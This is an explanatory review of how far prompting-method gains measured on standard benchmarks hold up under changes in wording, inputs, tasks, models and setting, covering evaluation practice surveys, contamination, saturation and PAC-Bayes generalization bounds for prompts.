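# Robustness and generalization of prompting methods beyond standard benchmark scores

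## What prompting methods are and what a benchmark score says about them

A prompting method is a technique that changes a language model's behaviour through its input, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, in contrast, changes the weights by training the model further on new data. Prompts take little effort to write and anyone with access to a model can try one, so the methods have multiplied. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) counted 58 for text alone in *The Prompt Report*. Researchers usually judge a method by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and call it an improvement if it beats some plainer prompt, the baseline. Whether the improvement holds outside the benchmark is a separate question.

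### The main kinds of method

The simplest prompting method is a hand-written instruction. To sort tweets by mood, Schulhoff and colleagues suggest "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}". This is a template, the fixed text and layout into which a program inserts each test question, here by replacing {TWEET} with a real tweet. The same instruction can have several wordings, which differ in phrasing but not in meaning. Another wording of this one is "Is this tweet positive or negative?"

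Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the question. A prompt might read "2+2: four", then "4+5: nine", then "8+0:", and the model has to infer from the pattern that it should add the numbers and spell out the result. The designer's choices include which examples to use and in what order.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer, either by asking for them or by showing an example. *The Prompt Report* gives an example in which Jack has two baskets with three balls in each. The solved answer writes out the multiplication before giving six, and a new question follows. A shorter version has no examples and just adds "Let's think step by step." Developers now also train reasoning models, which produce intermediate reasoning without being prompted for it.

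A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for a better-scoring prompt, usually by having a language model rewrite the current one after seeing its errors. ProTeGi, an optimizer that Schulhoff and colleagues describe, runs a batch of inputs through the current prompt and gives a language model the outputs and the correct answers. The language model criticises the prompt, ProTeGi uses the criticism to generate new candidates, and a selection algorithm picks among them. Starting from the tweet instruction above, such a search might produce a longer instruction that warns about sarcasm. RLPrompt, an optimizer that uses reinforcement learning, often produces prompts that are ungrammatical nonsense.

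A language model first converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is made of trained vectors that need not match any word. A developer might put twenty of these vectors in front of each tweet and adjust their values until the classifications improve.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before a user's messages. In one experiment in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the system prompt included an instruction to refuse questions about the Harry Potter books, and the user then asked which book a passage came from. A system prompt is defined by its position, so it can also contain solved examples, a request to reason in steps, or an instruction generated by an optimizer.

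### Five things that a score holds fixed

Suppose a paper reports that a chain-of-thought prompt scores 76% on a benchmark. That score comes from one model, one prompt template, one set of questions, one scorer (the rule or model that decides whether an answer is correct) and one group of decoding settings. Decoding settings control how software turns the model's probabilities into text, including how much randomness to allow and the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to generate. Changing any of these five can change the score, even though the method is still called chain-of-thought prompting.

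The scorer and the decoding settings can outweigh every other influence on a benchmark score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school-maths word problems, and varied only the maximum answer length. Accuracy was 0.08% with 8 tokens allowed, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. At the shorter limits, the software cut off most answers before the model reached a result. Asking a model to reason in steps makes its answers longer, so under a tight limit such a prompt could score lower than one that asks only for a number, simply because its answers were cut off.

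Scoring is hard because one correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Evaluators simplify the task by offering multiple choice or by using a pattern to extract an answer from the text. Verma scored the same saved GSM8K outputs with three such patterns. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases like "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

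Changing the prompting method can require changing the scorer. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that a rule that looks for the first matching label may have to look for the last one once the model writes out its reasoning. An evaluator who switches rules has changed both the prompting method and the scorer, but keeping the old rule may mean scoring the new method with a rule suited to the old one.

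The template's main instruction affects the score, but so do less obvious details, such as the order of its examples. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Verma reordered the same five solved examples and got accuracies from 35.8% to 69.8%. A benchmark's items are also only a sample, sometimes a small one. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so a 3-point difference is about five problems.

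The five also interact. Biderman and colleagues compared two common formats on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. One format lists lettered answer options in the prompt, and the other leaves them out. Listing the options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, so testing only Mistral would have wrongly suggested that the lettered format is better for all models. Template and decoding can also interact. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) found that the ranking of decoding methods could change with the template in diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once, while most models write them in order.

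Verma's figures come from one author's measurements on fairly small open models, often from a single sweep of settings, and some were taken under conditions no careful evaluator would choose. They show how large these effects can get but give little indication of how large they usually are. Still, they support Verma's advice to treat an MMLU result as a tuple of the score and all the conditions behind it. Those conditions should include the software used to run the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it, with the same prompts and decoding settings. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes that the same call can return different text even with the randomness set to zero.

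### Robustness, generalization and five kinds of change

Robustness is how little performance changes when something that should not matter, such as wording, changes. Generalization is how far a gain found on one set of inputs, tasks or models holds on others. The gain is the method's score minus the baseline's, measured under the same conditions. A prompt that scores the same under every wording but never beats the baseline is robust but offers no gain. A gain can also hold on harder inputs even though both scores fall.

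*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) instead treats robustness as one type of generalization, in which a model solves a task without relying on accidental patterns in its training data.

A benchmark score leaves at least five kinds of change untested. For the tweet classifier they would look like this:

- The wording changes. A colleague rewrites the instruction as a question, and nothing about the job is different. Experimenters have measured large swings from edits this small.
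- The input distribution changes, that is, the population from which the inputs come. The prompt now has to handle product reviews, or tweets from five years later.
- The task changes. The same style of prompt now has to detect sarcasm or insults.
- The model changes, because the vendor retires the old one or a cheaper one comes out.
- The setting of use changes. The prompt sits inside a customer-service tool, below a long system prompt, and users write several messages, paste in screenshots and ask for things that nobody planned for.

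Reusing a prompt unchanged on another model or task is called transfer.

Hupkes and colleagues formally distinguish the second kind of change from the third. In their notation, p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for that input. If only p(x) changes, the inputs have shifted but the task is the same. If p(y|x) changes, the correct answers have changed, as they do with a new task. Both can change at once. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Moving a sentiment prompt from one shop to another can therefore change which answers are correct, even though everyone involved would call it the same task.

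The setting of use is the hardest of the five to write down as a distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, argues that for language models the target includes inputs, goals and the form of the interaction. On that view, a prompt can be used in an unfamiliar setting even when the input sentences are familiar.

### Why a held-out test is not enough

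Careful researchers report a prompt's accuracy on held-out examples, which the prompt's designer or optimizer never saw. They usually collect one dataset, split it at random, tune the prompt on one part and test it on the other. This practice comes from machine learning generally. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), testing on a static set of examples has long been standard for deep learning.

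A random split can reveal a form of prompt overfitting, in which an improvement on the tuning data shrinks or reverses on other data. If a prompt does well only because it fits the particular tuning items, its score falls on the held-out part. But the same people wrote or labelled the items in both parts, in the same period and under the same guidelines, so any quirk of the collection appears in both. Hupkes and colleagues call this within-distribution evaluation. In symbols, P(tuning) = P(test), where P is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. An out-of-distribution test needs the two to differ, which means items from a different source or population than the data used to design or tune the prompt.

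Such a quirk appears in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues recount that in SNLI, a well-known dataset whose sentences came from crowd workers, negation words were a sign of contradiction. Models could often get the label right from the second sentence alone. An optimizer tuning on such data could arrive at an instruction that draws attention to words such as "not". The instruction would do equally well on the tuning and held-out items, but it would fail on sentence pairs whose writers had not tended to use negation for contradictions.

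### New to the prompt or new to the model

"Out-of-distribution" is ambiguous for prompting methods, because an input can differ from the data used to tune the prompt or from the much larger dataset used to train the model, and neither implies the other. For example, if a designer tunes a prompt on tweets and tests it on a famous set of film reviews, the reviews differ from the tuning data, but they may have been in the model's training data, labels included. If a firm instead splits last week's private support tickets at random, tunes on half and tests on the rest, this is an ordinary held-out test for the prompt, even though the tickets may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

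Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider this an open problem for all pretrained models. A good result on shifted data might mean that the method carries over, or that the shifted data were close to what the model had been trained on. Anyone can check the first sense, because designers know what they tuned on, but outsiders can't check the second if the developer keeps the training data secret. Researchers then rely on what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, one that they suppose exists but do not verify.

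The problem has only partial solutions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, so that a misspelt word is new to it. This gives excellent control, but a toy model is very different from the ones people use. Other researchers collect fresh data. Yu and colleagues cite ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken for the purpose, but add that newer training sets may eventually include it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, estimates how much its material overlaps with the training data of open models, and infers from the low overlap that the material is also new to closed models. This inference is reasonable, but a closed model could have trained on quite different data.

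Papers use "out-of-distribution" so loosely that the term alone means little. *Internal Causal Mechanisms* applies it both to a paraphrased template and to a 128-word passage when earlier passages had 10 to 64 words. The paraphrase changes the wording, while the longer passage changes the input, and a prompt could easily withstand one change but not the other.

### An invented example

The figures below are made up. A team compares a new prompting method with a baseline on one model. The main benchmark score comes from a held-out test with wording A. The team also tests two more wordings of each prompt, then runs wording A on inputs from another source.

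| Inputs | Wording | Method | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | A | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Original source | B | 71% | 72% | −1 |
| Original source | C | 69% | 68% | +1 |
| Original source | average of A, B and C | 72% | 70% | +2 |
| Another source | A | 61% | 63% | −2 |

If the team reported only the first row, it would correctly state a gain of 6 points. Averaged over the three wordings, the gain is 2 points, and under wording B the method scores below the baseline. If each side used its best wording, the gain would be 4 points (76 against 72). All three gains are defensible measures of how much the method helps, and they differ even though the inputs are the same. The method is also less robust to wording than the baseline, since its score varies by 7 points and the baseline's by 4.

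The gain reverses on the other source. Testing more wordings on the original items could not have revealed this, and neither could a larger held-out set from the original source. The last row also doesn't cover wordings B and C, under which the method might still come out ahead on the new inputs. Showing that the method helps on new inputs regardless of wording would require testing B and C on those inputs too, which would add four scores. The table doesn't cover other tasks, other models or live use.

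Chance also affects the scores. If each score rests on 1,000 items, the standard error of a score near 72% is about 1.4 points, so a 2-point difference in either direction is weak evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, has used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can give such scores narrower error bars that better reflect the actual uncertainty. Better error bars would help the team judge how far to trust the 6-point difference under wording A on the original source, but that figure would still not be an estimate for any other row.

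## Surveys of research practice: why standard benchmarks dominate and shifted data are rarely tested

The first row of that invented table, a held-out score on a standard benchmark, is the one most likely to appear in a published paper. A search found no count of how many prompting papers include an out-of-distribution test, so any percentage would be a guess. Several large reviews counted related things, such as which tasks papers use and where benchmark items come from, and these counts provide indirect evidence.

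### What prompting papers test

The most detailed of these reviews, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), covers chain-of-thought prompting. It started from all 4,642 papers at three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept those that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a prompt asking for the answer directly, on the same model and dataset. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

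The tasks range from translation to hate speech detection, so researchers do look beyond school maths. But almost all the gains from chain-of-thought prompting were in three categories. It beat direct answers by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

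Sprague and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 20 datasets and 14 models. These are the averages for prompts without solved examples, where "soft reasoning" means questions that need common sense and some further inference:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
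| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions comes partly from maths. MMLU, which is in that group, covers many subjects, but as much as 95% of the improvement on it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Someone building a history tutor could be encouraged by the average gain on MMLU and get no benefit from the method. Sprague and colleagues add that many papers on "reasoning" methods test only on maths. Such a paper may measure its gain on maths correctly, but that doesn't support a claim about reasoning in general.

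Testing a method on many datasets is also weaker evidence of generalization than it looks, because the prompt can change from one dataset to the next. For their own runs, Sprague and colleagues took some prompts from Meta's published evaluations of Llama 3.1 and others from the papers that introduced the datasets, and wrote the rest themselves. This is a sensible way to give each method a fair chance, but it doesn't show how a finished prompt performs on new data. Their literature review doesn't show this either, because they recorded only the best result when a paper tried several prompts of one kind, and they left out results on nonstandard subsets of datasets, which may have included some tests on altered inputs.

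Schulhoff and colleagues reviewed a wider set of 1,565 papers on prompting. They report that researchers who propose a technique usually test it on several models and datasets, partly to see how it transfers between models. But they measured the popularity of datasets by counting citations, which can't show how a paper divided its data or whether anything in the test was new to the prompt. They also note that nobody had yet compared hundreds of techniques across hundreds of models and benchmarks. As a first step, they tested six techniques on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 2,800 MMLU questions. Asking for reasoning without giving examples did worse than asking the question plainly, and few-shot prompting with worked reasoning did best.

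Another review, *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 150 papers and company blogs and sorted the tasks into six groups, one of which it calls real-world chat. That group consists of benchmarks built from material collected from real users, such as ShareGPT. The requests are more natural than exam questions, but they are still a fixed collection, so a prompt that does well on them has not been tested on what users ask later.

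Out-of-distribution tests would be hard to count even by reading all these papers, because authors use the term for different things. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) describes a test of "OOD" prompts on 1,000 film reviews from IMDb, a standard sentiment dataset. The reviews all came from the same source, but the style of the prompt varied, including whether the labels were "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". This is a useful test of robustness to wording, but someone counting from titles and abstracts would record it as a test on shifted data.

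### Construct validity

We can know which datasets researchers use without knowing what a higher score on them means. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly, so they use questionnaires as proxies. Similarly, researchers use GSM8K as a proxy for mathematical reasoning.

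For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that introduce benchmarks. The review covers the kind of test that prompting papers use, but it is not a survey of prompting papers themselves. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language. About 43% reused data from existing benchmarks for at least some items. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible items, and 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they used datasets that were easy to get.

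Convenience sampling can narrow a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. Similarly, a chain-of-thought prompt that improves AIME scores might help more or less with long multiplication, and AIME results wouldn't show which.

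A prompt can also raise a score by improving a skill that the benchmark was not meant to measure. In the same review, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can be difficult for a model in itself. A new prompt that only explains the format better can raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. That gain is useful to a developer who needs the format, but it would disappear on tasks that call for plain text.

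Researchers can check for such problems by comparing tests. A benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Among the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% presented any evidence of validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

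These percentages are rough. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, coding error alone could not plausibly turn "fewer than 10%" into a majority.

### Why researchers rely on benchmarks

The most obvious attraction of standard benchmarks is that they have an answer key. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, which a short program can do. Freer answers need a judge. For two datasets with such answers, Sprague and colleagues used models from the GPT-4o family to decide whether an answer was right or how good it was, so a second model's mistakes also affect the score. Researchers may therefore pay less attention to goals that have no answer key. Do and colleagues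 found no prompting method designed to balance factual accuracy with creativity, which fits this explanation, though one missing method is weak evidence.

Researchers want labelled questions so they can score answers, but modified questions can be labelled too, so this doesn't explain why they stay with the familiar ones. GSM8K-Hard, for example, replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, and a program can still check the new answers.

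A better reason for using the same questions as everyone else is to compare results with earlier papers, though in practice this helps less than one might expect. Sprague and colleagues counted a result only if a single paper had run both chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts on the same model and dataset. They were right not to compare scores across papers, since differences in templates, scorers and decoding settings can outweigh the effect of the prompt. Even with a shared benchmark, comparing methods from different papers usually requires running them again under matched conditions.

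Benchmarks also take little work to use, and a case study by Schulhoff and colleagues shows how much work it can take to do without one. The task was to find signs of "entrapment", a feeling of being trapped that can precede a suicidal crisis, in posts from an online support forum. Two trained coders labelled 221 posts, and an expert prompt engineer then spent about 20 hours developing a prompt over 47 recorded steps. For their MMLU experiment, the same researchers could download the questions and answers, but they still ran only a fifth of the questions in each category.

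The case study also shows why anyone who improves prompts systematically wants a single number to aim at. The engineer judged each prompt by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant posts that get flagged). The first technique he evaluated had perfect recall but a precision of only 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. The best prompt he found raised F1 to 0.53 with a precision of 0.86, but its recall was 0.38, so it missed 62% of the posts that the coders had marked. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which Schulhoff and colleagues think is probably wrong for this problem.

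A prompt optimizer depends even more on a target score, since it has no other way to compare prompts. But that score can come from any labelled data, including 221 forum posts. The need for a target explains why developers tune prompts against a score, but cost and habit have to explain why they choose a standard benchmark.

Reviewers' expectations may be part of the reason researchers keep using standard benchmarks. Reviewers would probably object if a paper on reasoning left out GSM8K. Sprague, Bean and their colleagues can't confirm this from their data, because they read published papers and not referees' reports.

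### Why tests on shifted data are harder

Testing on shifted data is difficult partly because training data are secret, so outsiders can't confirm that an input is new to the model. That is a poor reason to skip the test, because a team can still look for items from a source it didn't use for its prompt.

Finding those items with correct labels is a more serious obstacle. Companies have records of real use, but these contain customers' private messages and seldom include correct answers. When researchers use private data, others can't examine the result. In Sprague and colleagues' review, one of the largest chain-of-thought gains outside maths and logic came from a proprietary dataset for evaluating dialogue. Essay-scoring results elsewhere in the literature showed no such improvement, and outsiders can't find out why without the data.

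When the material is public, a small hand-labelled sample can be enough to show how well a prompt works on the data it was meant for and to reveal specific flaws. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) describes a project that used a prompted model to label 56,800 research papers for details such as how the data were split. After tuning the prompt on one labelled set, the researchers hand-labelled 160 papers drawn at random from the full collection. Most scores were similar to or higher than those on the tuning set. The F1 score for data splits fell slightly, from 81.48% to 79.56%, and the researchers traced 60% of the errors to one cause. The prompt was written for papers with training, validation and test sets, so it produced false negatives for papers that deliberately had no validation set.

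The number of runs grows quickly as wordings, datasets and models are combined, so even a large study has to leave some combinations out. Sprague and colleagues ran their main comparison on 14 models and 20 datasets, but they compared four common chain-of-thought phrases on only one model and seven datasets. The phrases made little difference on average, but it is unknown whether this would hold for the other 13 models.

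The models in a longer study are also more likely to change or disappear before it ends. Schulhoff and colleagues call it prompt drift when the same prompt starts to give different results because a company has updated the model behind its service. A team that spends six months collecting new data may no longer have access to the model that produced its earlier scores. It then has to repeat the original tests on the replacement or publish results for a model that is no longer in use.

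Finally, a method that fails to generalize is presumably harder to publish. If an author already has a good benchmark result, a test on shifted data can easily weaken the paper, and omitting it has no consequence unless a reviewer asks for it. This bias is hard to detect from published papers alone, but Sprague and colleagues' two sets of results allow a partial check. Inflated published gains should shrink when outsiders measure them, but the average gain in maths was larger in the new runs (27.6 points) than in the literature (12.3 points). However, the models and datasets differed, and the review included papers where chain-of-thought was only a side comparison and the authors had no stake in its success, unlike authors who test their own method.

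### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test items or near copies of them. Bean and colleagues warn that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, because benchmark questions circulate widely online. Comparisons between models then become unreliable, since a model trained on more of the test items can score higher without being more capable.

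Two prompts on the same model share the same exposure, so it might seem that contamination cancels out. It does so only under a special condition. Let *m* be the share of items that the model has memorised, *g* the new prompt's gain over the baseline on items it has not memorised, and *h* the gain on items it has. The gain on the whole benchmark is then

(1 − *m*) × *g* + *m* × *h*

which differs from *g*, the gain on fresh items, by *m* × (*h* − *g*). The distortion disappears if the two gains are equal. Otherwise it can go either way, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the model has memorised 30% of the items and gives the right answer to all of them under both prompts, so that *h* is zero. A true gain of 10 points on fresh items then shows up as 7. Now suppose the training data included worked solutions, and that asking for steps leads the model to reproduce them while asking for a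 bare answer does not. If *h* is 20 points and *g* is 2, the benchmark shows a gain of 7.4 points, most of which would vanish on new questions.

Little of the usual evidence on contamination bears on *h*. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models scored significantly lower on newly written questions similar to GSM8K, which they take as a likely sign of contamination. But lower scores don't show whether the gain from a prompt also dropped. Testing that requires running both prompts on both the old and the new questions. Sprague and colleagues included GSM8K-Hard partly because models may have overfitted GSM8K, but its larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so either factor could change the gain. They acknowledge that they did not otherwise address contamination of particular models.

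A prompting method can also become fitted to a benchmark that the model has never seen. Bean and colleagues argue that as researchers keep trying to improve on a popular test, the techniques they develop come to suit that test in particular. If a hundred teams try prompts on GSM8K and publish the ones that do well, some of the published methods will happen to suit GSM8K. An individual team's held-out split doesn't prevent this field-wide prompt overfitting, because the selection takes place across teams. The selection also biases comparisons in favour of new methods, since the plain baseline prompt has usually not gone through it. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items when a benchmark is released, which would let later researchers check for this overfitting.

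Saturation is the crowding of scores near the top of a benchmark. It makes the best models hard to rank, and it also limits how much a prompt can improve a model's score, since the gain can't exceed the gap between the model's direct-answer score and 100%. In Sprague and colleagues' results on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o mini from 82.6% to 93.3%, a gain of 10.7 points. The larger GPT-4o already scored 95.3% with a direct answer and rose to 96.0%. No prompt could have raised its score by more than 4.7 points, so the two gains don't show that the method suits the smaller model better. Room for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain either, as Claude 3 Haiku scored 89.3% with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

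A researcher who wants to show an improvement therefore needs a weaker model or a harder benchmark, and the result may not carry over to the stronger model that a company would use. Small gains near the ceiling are also hard to tell from noise. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Sprague and colleagues ran such tests on the commonsense, knowledge and soft reasoning datasets, with a strict threshold to account for the number of comparisons. Chain-of-thought showed a significant benefit in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor MMLU-Pro, where it mainly helped with maths.

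### The case for a shared fixed test

Despite these faults, a shared fixed test makes methods comparable in a way that separate private tests can't. Suppose one company tries a prompt on its emails and reports a gain of 8 points, while another tries a different prompt on its contracts and reports a gain of 3. Nobody can tell whether the prompts or the documents made the difference. If both companies use the same documents, model and scorer, only the prompts can explain the difference.

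The best evidence for this defence of benchmarks is that researchers used them to find the limits of chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues could identify where the method helped because many papers had reported results on named datasets. They could trace the improvement on MMLU to questions with equals signs because the questions are public. The proprietary dialogue dataset, in contrast, remains an unexplained exception.

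Critics of current benchmarks do not want to abandon them either. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K and concluded that it is generally a valid measure of performance on grade school maths. They recommend adding tests with reworded questions and a set of held-out items, and taking more care when generalizing from maths problems to logical reasoning.

This is a good argument for fixed, shared tests, but it doesn't require the test data to come from the same source as the tuning data. A second fixed dataset from a different source would make methods just as comparable, and would also test whether their gains hold when the source changes. The main drawback is that earlier papers have no scores on it, so someone has to rerun the old methods.

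## Theory: what can be proved about how a prompt generalizes

Rerunning old methods on a second dataset takes work, so it would help to know in advance how far to trust a prompt's measured error. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, offers guarantees about this. The standard guarantees all assume that the new items come from the same distribution as the old ones.

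### A bound for a prompt chosen from a finite set

Suppose a designer measures a prompt's error rate on *n* labelled items drawn independently from one distribution. Let *r* be the measured rate and *R* the true rate over the whole distribution. If the designer fixed the prompt before seeing the items, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that *R* exceeds *r* by more than *ε* is at most e^(−2*nε*²).

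A designer who tries many prompts and keeps the best has many chances to be fooled by luck. To allow for this, assign every possible prompt a prior probability *P* before seeing any items, so that the probabilities sum to at most 1. Next, choose *δ*, the total risk of a wrong guarantee that the designer will accept, and give each prompt a share of it equal to *δ* × *P*. Setting e^(−2*nε*²) equal to that share and solving for *ε* gives

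*R* ≤ *r* + √[ (ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*) ]

The shares sum to at most *δ*, so with probability at least 1 − *δ* the inequality holds for every prompt at once. It therefore holds for the prompt the designer chooses, even if the choice is made after looking at the errors. The term ln(1/*P*) accounts for this choice and is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, even if it doesn't reflect anyone's belief about which prompts are good, but a poor prior gives a loose bound.

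With 1,000 items and *δ* = 0.05, ln(1/*δ*) is about 3, and the bound works out as follows:

| How the designer chose the prompt | Cost in nats | Allowed gap | Items needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one prompt in advance | 0 | 0.04 | about 600 |
| Picked from 100 candidates, equal priors | 4.6 | 0.06 | about 1,500 |
| Searched 100-token prompts, language-model prior | 200 | 0.32 | about 41,000 |
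| Searched 100-token prompts, uniform prior | 1,082 | 0.74 | about 217,000 |

The last row treats every sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 as equally likely, so the complexity term is 100 × ln(50,000). A prompt with a measured error of 10% could then have a true error as high as 84%, so the bound rules out very little. The row above it takes the prior from a language model and assumes 2 nats per token, which means the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 7. Under such a prior, the complexity term is small for ordinary prose and large for the ungrammatical strings that some optimizers produce.

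A loose bound is not evidence that a prompt has overfitted. It only means that this argument can't rule overfitting out.

The bound also applies to one prompt's error, while a gain is the difference between two prompts' errors. On any one item, that difference ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single error, so the allowed gap doubles. Even with both prompts fixed in advance, a measured gain on 1,000 items would have to exceed 7.7 points to guarantee an improvement, so the 6-point gain in the invented example would be too small. Statistical tests that use the observed variation require a smaller gain, but they usually rely on approximations that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need.

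### How tight the bounds are in practice

The idea of using a language model as the prior comes from *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which applies when the designer ends up with a probability distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. The penalty term in this bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution has moved from the prior. For a single prompt, this term reduces to ln(1/*P*), and the bound is nearly the same as the one above.

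Akinwande and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify images, a designer writes a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text fits best. They used both handwritten texts and a greedy search, which kept adding whichever token most reduced the error on the tuning images. They also ran the search with some labels randomly changed to wrong ones. As they changed more labels, accuracy on the tuning and test images fell together, which suggests that the search couldn't find texts that memorised the wrong labels.

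*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses a more informative prior to address the case where designers have only a few hundred examples. The language model first receives a sentence about the task, which makes sensible prompts more probable and so reduces their penalty in the bound. On a hate-speech task, this reduced the penalty for "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 nats to 26.9. The paper also proves a bound on the average gap when the designer uses some of the labelled items to choose the prior, but only the remaining items then count towards the sample size.

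The table below shows the main results from the two papers. The hate-speech row is for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had the lowest bound.

| Task | Tuning error | Test error | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, searched texts | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet images, handwritten texts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, only 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
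| Hate speech, 150 to 300 examples | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The first two bounds are tight by the standards of deep learning. The lowest earlier bound for ImageNet that Akinwande and colleagues list is 40.9%, though for a different kind of classifier. But the new ImageNet bound still allows the error to rise by 7.6 points from tuning data to test data, while the actual rise was 1.3 points. The bounds are much weaker with little data. The 46.8% bound on a yes-or-no question is barely below the 50% error expected from random guessing, and Madras and colleagues concede that it may be too high to be useful by itself.

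They suggest that the bound may be more useful as a target for the optimizer. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with the lowest tuning error (8.7%) but a test error of 14.1%. Optimizing the bound with informative priors produced short prompts with test errors of 11.2% and 10.4%. This is consistent with the penalty term discouraging overfitting, but the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, and there was only one task.

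The evidence from CLIP may not carry over to long instructions for a chat model, since CLIP's class texts are short and its task is narrow. Akinwande and colleagues point out that another assumption is that CLIP never saw the tuning images during its own training, which outsiders can't check. If it did, the penalty for the prompt's complexity no longer accounts for everything fitted to those images. The results also don't cover soft prompts, whose values vary continuously and so can't be counted like sequences of tokens.

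### What trial and error costs

A designer with enough labelled data can avoid most of the penalty by testing the finished prompt on fresh items. The first row of the numerical example then applies, and the allowed gap is 0.04. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) work out what happens when designers keep reusing the same validation items instead.

If someone tests *M* fixed prompts on *k* validation items and keeps the best, the winner's score overstates its true performance by at most √(ln *M* / (2*k*)) on average. For 64 prompts and 1,000 items, that is 4.6 points. No general bound can be much tighter, because cases can be constructed in which the winner is just the luckiest prompt. When the designer repeatedly tests and rewrites a prompt, each round can add to the overstatement. The number of drafts is not enough to bound it, because each draft may carry information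 about the validation items.

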